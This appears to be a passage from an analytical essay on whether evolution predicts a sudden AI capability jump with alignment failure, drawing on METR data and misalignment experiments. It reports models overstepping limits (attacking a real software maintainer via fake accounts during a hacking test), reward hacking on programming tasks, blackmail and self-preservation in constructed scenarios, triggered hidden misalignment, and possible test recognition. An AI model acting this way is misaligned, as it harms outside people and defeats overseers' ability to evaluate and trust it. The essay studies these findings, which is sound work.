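Pope thinks culture would have produced the leap anyway, so the leap isn't evidence for or against H. He makes the same point with a story about EVO-Inc., a carmaker whose clowns used landmines as hubcaps. Engineers who saw only EVO-Inc.'s crash records might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop a fuel tank from catching fire.

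His general rule is to work out what caused the outcome in each case and transfer only lessons about causes the cases share. For example, in both AI training and human history, more learning leads to more progress. Culture suddenly allowed humans to preserve vastly more learning, so for human history this predicts an explosion. For AI it predicts only that larger training runs will keep helping, which developers already knew.

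The rule is a good one, but applying it requires knowing the causes, and another critic doubts that anyone knows them well enough here. Animals have many ways of passing on what they learn or build. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the brain respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which could help the young copy their parents. If passing on more would have brought such large benefits, it is odd that animals went so long without evolving to do it, since the means already existed.

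The critic suggests that early humans may have had plenty of capacity to pass on knowledge but none valuable enough to pass on. If reciting one particular string of 128 bits cast a spell that made people 50% fitter, any ape could teach the string to its young, but there would be no benefit until somebody stumbled on it. Fitness would then jump suddenly. Fire, or the first scraps of language, might have been like this. If so, the human leap came from a lucky discovery, and nobody can rule out a similar discovery in AI.

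A defender of Pope replied that these channels are far weaker than speech. A young monkey may copy what its mother does without learning why it works, and a beaver does not learn from a dam how to build a better one. This seems right, and it suggests a more careful version of Pope's claim, that animals could pass on some learning but could not keep improving it. But that version still doesn't explain what started the process in humans.

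Someone unsure about this should give a likelihood between Pope's and the one he attributes to Soares. Suppose you are 70% confident that culture would have produced the leap even if H is false, and otherwise give the leap a 10% chance. Then its probability if H is false is

$$0.7\times1 + 0.3\times0.1 = 0.73$$

and the likelihood ratio is 1/0.73, or about 1.4. If you began with a 20% probability for H, you should now give it about 26%. The human leap is then some evidence for a general tendency, though much too little to support a confident prediction.

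### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz objected that if civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have counted this as evidence against a sharp left turn. He concluded that what actually happened must be evidence for one. Pope answered that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly everything he believes about how learning works.

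Mowshowitz is right about which way the evidence points, but that doesn't make it strong. The more confidently you expected the human leap, the less its occurrence should change your mind, even though its absence would have been strong evidence against the view that led you to expect it.

He also thinks Pope's carmaker story supports the opposite conclusion. If a company had used landmines as hubcaps and still built the world's best cars, people would learn something important about whether to trust companies with obvious dangers. But that lesson would be about institutions, so it would not apply to evolution.

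Pope argued that to repeat the human leap, a developer would have to deliberately build an inner learner with no training in human values, give it billions of times the resources of the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz replied that an inner learner could be dangerous without anyone intending to build it, and that it would only need to be better than the outer process at what matters, not billions of times stronger. His warning is fair about AI in general. Pope's conditions apply only to a leap with the same causes as ours, so showing that such a leap is far-fetched does not rule out other kinds.

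Pope himself named two ways a sudden jump could happen. AI could speed up the development of better AI by contributing to the research, or it could seek out new training data, for instance by running its own biology experiments. Mowshowitz considers both the same thing as culture. He compares AI improving other AIs to people working out how to teach other people, and AI gathering training data to people writing textbooks for their children.

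Pope sees a moderate resemblance for data but little for research, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than culture was, since neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz questions this. He argues that if an AI could do a human researcher's job, a company could run many copies of it at machine speed, and the whole change might take a few years, compared with decades for the information age and centuries for the industrial age.

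Pope's own reasoning supports a warning about a sudden jump. Culture mattered because it let learning build on earlier learning, and AI research done by AI would do that too. But this argument depends on a fact about AI research that people can measure directly, so it doesn't need the human example.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Measurements of how much AI speeds up programmers have changed quickly. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial where experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that newer tools were speeding programmers up, but that the trials no longer gave reliable figures. Some programmers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and many ran AI agents on several tasks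 at once.

METR's autumn study looked at Anthropic's results as a whole and estimated that the company gained about as much on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. They also found no bottleneck to progress, though AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

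The size of the change is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Also, most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply about the researchers themselves. If only the algorithms are improving faster, and not the supply of training computation, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computation has not changed,

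$$\text{speed-up in labour} = (\text{speed-up in algorithms})^2$$

which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the figure to about 10. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which agrees with Cotra's estimate. But such impressions can be very wrong, as they were for the programmers in METR's 2025 trial.

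These results support Pope's expectation that progress through AI research would be less abrupt than progress through culture. If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the rate of progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips and experiments. By Pope's figures, culture was 100,000 times as fast as selection. But Mowshowitz is concerned that the rate will keep rising if each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next, and Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

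### How smoothly abilities have grown

A sharp left turn should also show up as a sudden jump in what AI can do. The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long those tasks take a human programmer. Readers can use these figures to calculate how fast the time horizons were doubling.

| Model | Released | Task length | Doubling time since the model above |
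|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

AI progress sped up, but no model jumped from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take them months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled about every 3.5 months since 2024, half the earlier doubling time. It also reports that Epoch AI's index of general ability began rising about twice as fast in early 2024.

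The longest tasks are the least certain part of the record. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

One possible break came in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but Anthropic's unreleased models show a faster trend. Either way, the change is much smaller than the human leap Soares describes. His prediction was also about mastery of subjects far from an AI's training, whereas much of the measured gain is in programming, on which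 developers train their models heavily. This fits Pope's view that an AI's abilities follow the distribution of its training data, although programming is also one of the easiest skills to test.

However, smooth curves are weaker evidence against a sudden jump than they seem. Pope thinks our ancestors' brains also improved smoothly. Testing individual apes and early humans every thousand years might have shown no break, because the big change came when separate brains began to build on one another's work. Tests of one model at a time could miss a similar change in AI. It is more likely to show up in a company's overall rate of progress, which is where METR found the doubling.

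### Whether alignment would keep up

None of these measurements tests the other half of Soares's prediction, that alignment will fail when AI abilities suddenly increase. Pope expects alignment to hold. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and did not expect any of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. For example, methods for training a model on human ratings kept working when developers changed how they balanced a network's size against its training data. He expects discoveries made by AIs doing research to cause problems similar to those caused by human researchers' discoveries, which engineers can fix. Mowshowitz replies that this shows only that the techniques work at present levels of ability, while Soares predicts failure at higher ones.

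Pope is more worried about AI that keeps refining its own training data, because models get their values mainly from data and small shifts could build up over many rounds. He still considers the risk manageable. But even if every problem has an ordinary fix, engineers need time to find it, and if progress runs twice as fast, they have half as long to deal with the same number of new problems.

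## What experiments on AI models add to the arguments from biology

Some critics of the evolution argument think that direct evidence should now replace analogies. The average death toll of past wars may be a reasonable starting point for guessing how many people the next war will kill, but it hardly matters once there is evidence about the war itself. Twenty years ago nobody could train anything like today's models, so a comparison with natural selection may have been among the best evidence available. Researchers can now train a model, change one thing about its training, and measure what it does in situations it wasn't trained on.

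Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such tests reveal little about the case that matters, because an AI that people can test without risking their lives "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports their comparison with a spacecraft bound for Mars that engineers have tested only on Earth. He points out that they do not make clear why they expect such a sharp difference between the two regimes. A sudden jump in AI ability would explain it, but whether one will happen is uncertain. Engineers also learn a lot about spacecraft from tests on Earth. Similarly, experiments on present models can show how training shapes a network, which is what the biological arguments are about, even if they can't show what an AI would do with a real chance of taking over.

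Yudkowsky and Soares say that you don't get what you train for, while Barnett and colleagues say that you do. In both slogans, "what you train for" can mean either what the developers wanted or what training rewarded.

### Agents that ran past the coin

The first clear demonstrations came from video games. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

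Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar failure that year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that did so. When the researchers swapped in a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it despite losing points.

These agents did what Hubinger and his co-authors had predicted in their 2019 thought experiment about red doors, so "you don't get what you train for" correctly describes what can happen. But the reward in CoinRun never distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned one of these two rewarded behaviors. Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent missed the coin much less often if they moved it in a small percentage of the training levels, so the failure was easy to fix once somebody had noticed it. Unlike language models, the agents also started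 with no knowledge of what people want.

### One bad habit that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a failure in language models that researchers call *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned a finished model, meaning that they trained it a little further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with some code, and the answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it.

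In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they wanted flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The same flawed answers then did not seem to make the model broadly misaligned, which suggests that the misalignment came from what the code implied about whoever would write it.

That character seems to have been in the models already. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that bad training in four unrelated subjects drew on one shared pattern of internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding the pattern to a model without the bad training caused it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar patterns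 and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Models trained on examples of insecure code learn to write it, but they also show hostility that was not in the examples. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can change far more than its target. It also weakens the hope that a bias towards simple solutions will favour honesty over a list of cases where lying is rewarded. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research arguing that a similar bias causes the broad change, because "be a bad character" is easier to learn than "write bad code and otherwise behave well".

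The results fit less well with the claim that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured models' internal activity on a set of questions before fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples also change in nearly the same direction, according to research cited in *Knowingly Wrong*. These results show that the side effects of training are not random, but they concern small changes to models that researchers already have. Predicting what a much more capable system would want is harder.

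### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Mixing the bad examples with good ones appears to solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code combined with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. The researchers then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code.

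| Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary format (up to 90% insecure code) | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

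Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large network to have room for separate patterns of behaviour, some of which developers never see, and these models had such patterns. Barnett and colleagues dismiss the odd behaviour that hostile users provoke with exotic prompts as evidence for this, because a future AI need not work in surroundings that select its inputs to make it fail. Their objection doesn't apply to a prompt about a fishing trip, which is ordinary. On the other hand, the researchers had put the poison in the recipes themselves, and further training on good examples helped a lot. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code, training on another 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation lowered its rate of misaligned answers in the code format to 0.41%.

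### Permission to cheat

Although developers rarely set out to train a model on sabotage, they often reward cheating by accident. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this training could also produce emergent misalignment, and the researchers substantially reduced it by changing the prompts to say that reward hacking was allowed.

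Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, independently studied this technique in simpler cases. When they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, it replied to new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When given new questions without the instruction, the new model reliably answered in French. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish answers, training on them changed the model's general habits less.

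The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded every training example, the model still learned to write insecure code but was much less hostile elsewhere than when trained without the instruction. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a very similar one that left out the error did not. Training the model to profess odd but harmless tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made it somewhat misaligned, for reasons that are less clear. The "malicious, evil" instruction reduced that misalignment too.

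This result partly supports both slogans. The model behaved much the same during training with and without the extra sentence, yet it generalised differently. A developer who knows only which behaviour was rewarded therefore cannot predict how the model will behave elsewhere, which is a central claim of the evolution argument. But the developers could change the result by changing what the behaviour meant, as parents can teach a child to bluff at cards without teaching the child to lie. Natural selection favoured whatever worked and had no way to limit a trick to games.

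The method is also less reliable than it first appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Without any special instruction during training, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same unusual format as those answers. They then repeated the training ten times with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of these models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. But the persona often came back when the prompt said "When roleplaying, be funny!", and sometimes even when it said never to adopt unexpected characters. A differently worded training instruction suppressed the persona much better.

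These models all started from the same model and trained on the same examples, but with the "be funny" prompt, some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that training the same AI twice might give it different preferences, though the name a model gives itself is very different from a preference. When the training was more like Anthropic's, with the model learning from answers it had produced itself, the hidden misalignment was smaller but did not disappear.

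### A test that reached real people

Unlike these researchers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was not trying to produce bad behaviour when it encountered some in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

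In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the run with a simulated internet and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. With about four of these in its notes, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack, or continued preparing one, in every replay, even with all 16. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

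Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on which question the researchers asked. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Learning what natural selection favoured does not make people want it, and Mythos 5 could likewise state the rule without following it. Internet access had also given the model an option that the exercise's designers had not intended it to use, and Soares expects trouble to start when a model gains such options. The incident therefore fits "you don't get what you train for" if "what you train for" means what Anthropic wanted.

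It may also fit the opposite slogan, if we judge by what training rewarded. Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that let the task continue. They suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks and so favoured reasoning that reached convenient conclusions. They could not examine the training, so their evidence is indirect.

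They also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour is. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
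| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Two models scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring because the model seems mostly to have been unable to carry out an attack. A 2025 essay, *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that developers keep applying more reinforcement learning and models just get better at following developers' intentions. On this test, however, OpenAI's models got worse as they became more capable, with scores rising from 0% to 7% to 32%. (GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was getting were fabricated.) Anthropic's models got much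 worse with Mythos 5 and then much better.

That improvement could be real, or the newer models could have recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be under test in only 2% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. This problem does not arise in natural selection or dog breeding, because the animals cannot know that they are being selected.

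### Alien drives or human ones

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that most AIs are helpful to most users. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they argue that an AI with strange drives would act helpfully in ordinary cases too, so the evidence has to come from unusual ones. They list six kinds:

- Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and scheming
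- several models choosing to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario Anthropic constructed
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks
- xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT flattering people excessively after an update
- chatbots driving users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They say these cases are just what one would expect if AIs have alien drives.

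Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare in AI, as it is in people. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them.

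They are right that the items on the list look human, and the experiments on emergent misalignment help to explain why. Models learn from human writing, which is full of villains. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a related point against the premise that AI motives will be alien: training on so much human text plausibly gives models human-like ideas of honesty and harmlessness.

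But a model trained to imitate people will misbehave in recognisably human ways whether or not its drives are human, so the list is weak evidence for either side. The triggers for this behaviour may be more revealing. A person does not become malicious when asked to write an answer as Python code, or start claiming to be Hitler when told to be funny. The malicious character these models adopt comes from human stories, but its triggers resemble nothing in human psychology. By contrast, Mythos 5's habit of finding reasons to believe what suited it is a common human failing.

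It is also unclear how reassuring it should be for an AI to be humanlike. Hitler's drives were human, and a superintelligent AI with the same drives would be a disaster. The argument from Barnett and his colleagues requires AI to resemble decent people, and to still do so when it is much more powerful.

### What would count against either side

Barnett and colleagues say that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot be falsified. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them, yet Yudkowsky and Soares treat this friendly behaviour as almost no evidence against their theory, because companies train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

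The comparison leaves out that we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, including that very few of them poison anyone. We have no such record for AIs far more capable than ourselves. But the complaint has merit. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss experiments in which Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful. They say this is not strong evidence that the models care about harmlessness, because a model that cared only about some flawed substitute for it would resist too. If so, a smarter Claude might invent a way to satisfy the substitute without being harmless, much as people invented contraception and could have sex without reproducing.

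That is a fair reading of those experiments. Supporters of the theory can also say they predicted long ago that an AI would resist changes to its goals. But an AI with good goals would resist too, so we can't tell from the successful prediction which kind of AI we have.

Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat bad behaviour in unusual cases as evidence for their view without treating good behaviour there as evidence against it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model misbehaves in a certain test with a probability of 90% if their theory is right and 60% if it is wrong. Then

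$$\text{if it misbehaves: } \frac{0.9}{0.6}=1.5 \qquad \text{if it behaves well: } \frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.25$$

Bad behaviour would raise the odds that their theory is right by half, and good behaviour would cut them to a quarter. They could answer that no test of a weak model matters, but then their six examples would not matter either. They ought to accept it as evidence against their theory if a series of increasingly capable models stay within bounds when they have the means to do otherwise and show no sign of suspecting a test. The results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would be a start if researchers could rule out that the models suspected a test.

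Barnett and his colleagues have a similar difficulty. Human beings have committed nearly every kind of crime, so a theory that AIs have human drives can explain almost any bad behaviour. They call hidden hostile motives implausible for lack of specific evidence, so they would presumably accept such evidence if somebody found it, for instance by looking inside a network. A model that gave up reward to pursue something no person has ever wanted should also trouble them. They argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them. It would count against this argument if unsanctioned attacks kept becoming more common from one generation to the next despite such fixes, as they did in OpenAI's three models on the institute's test.
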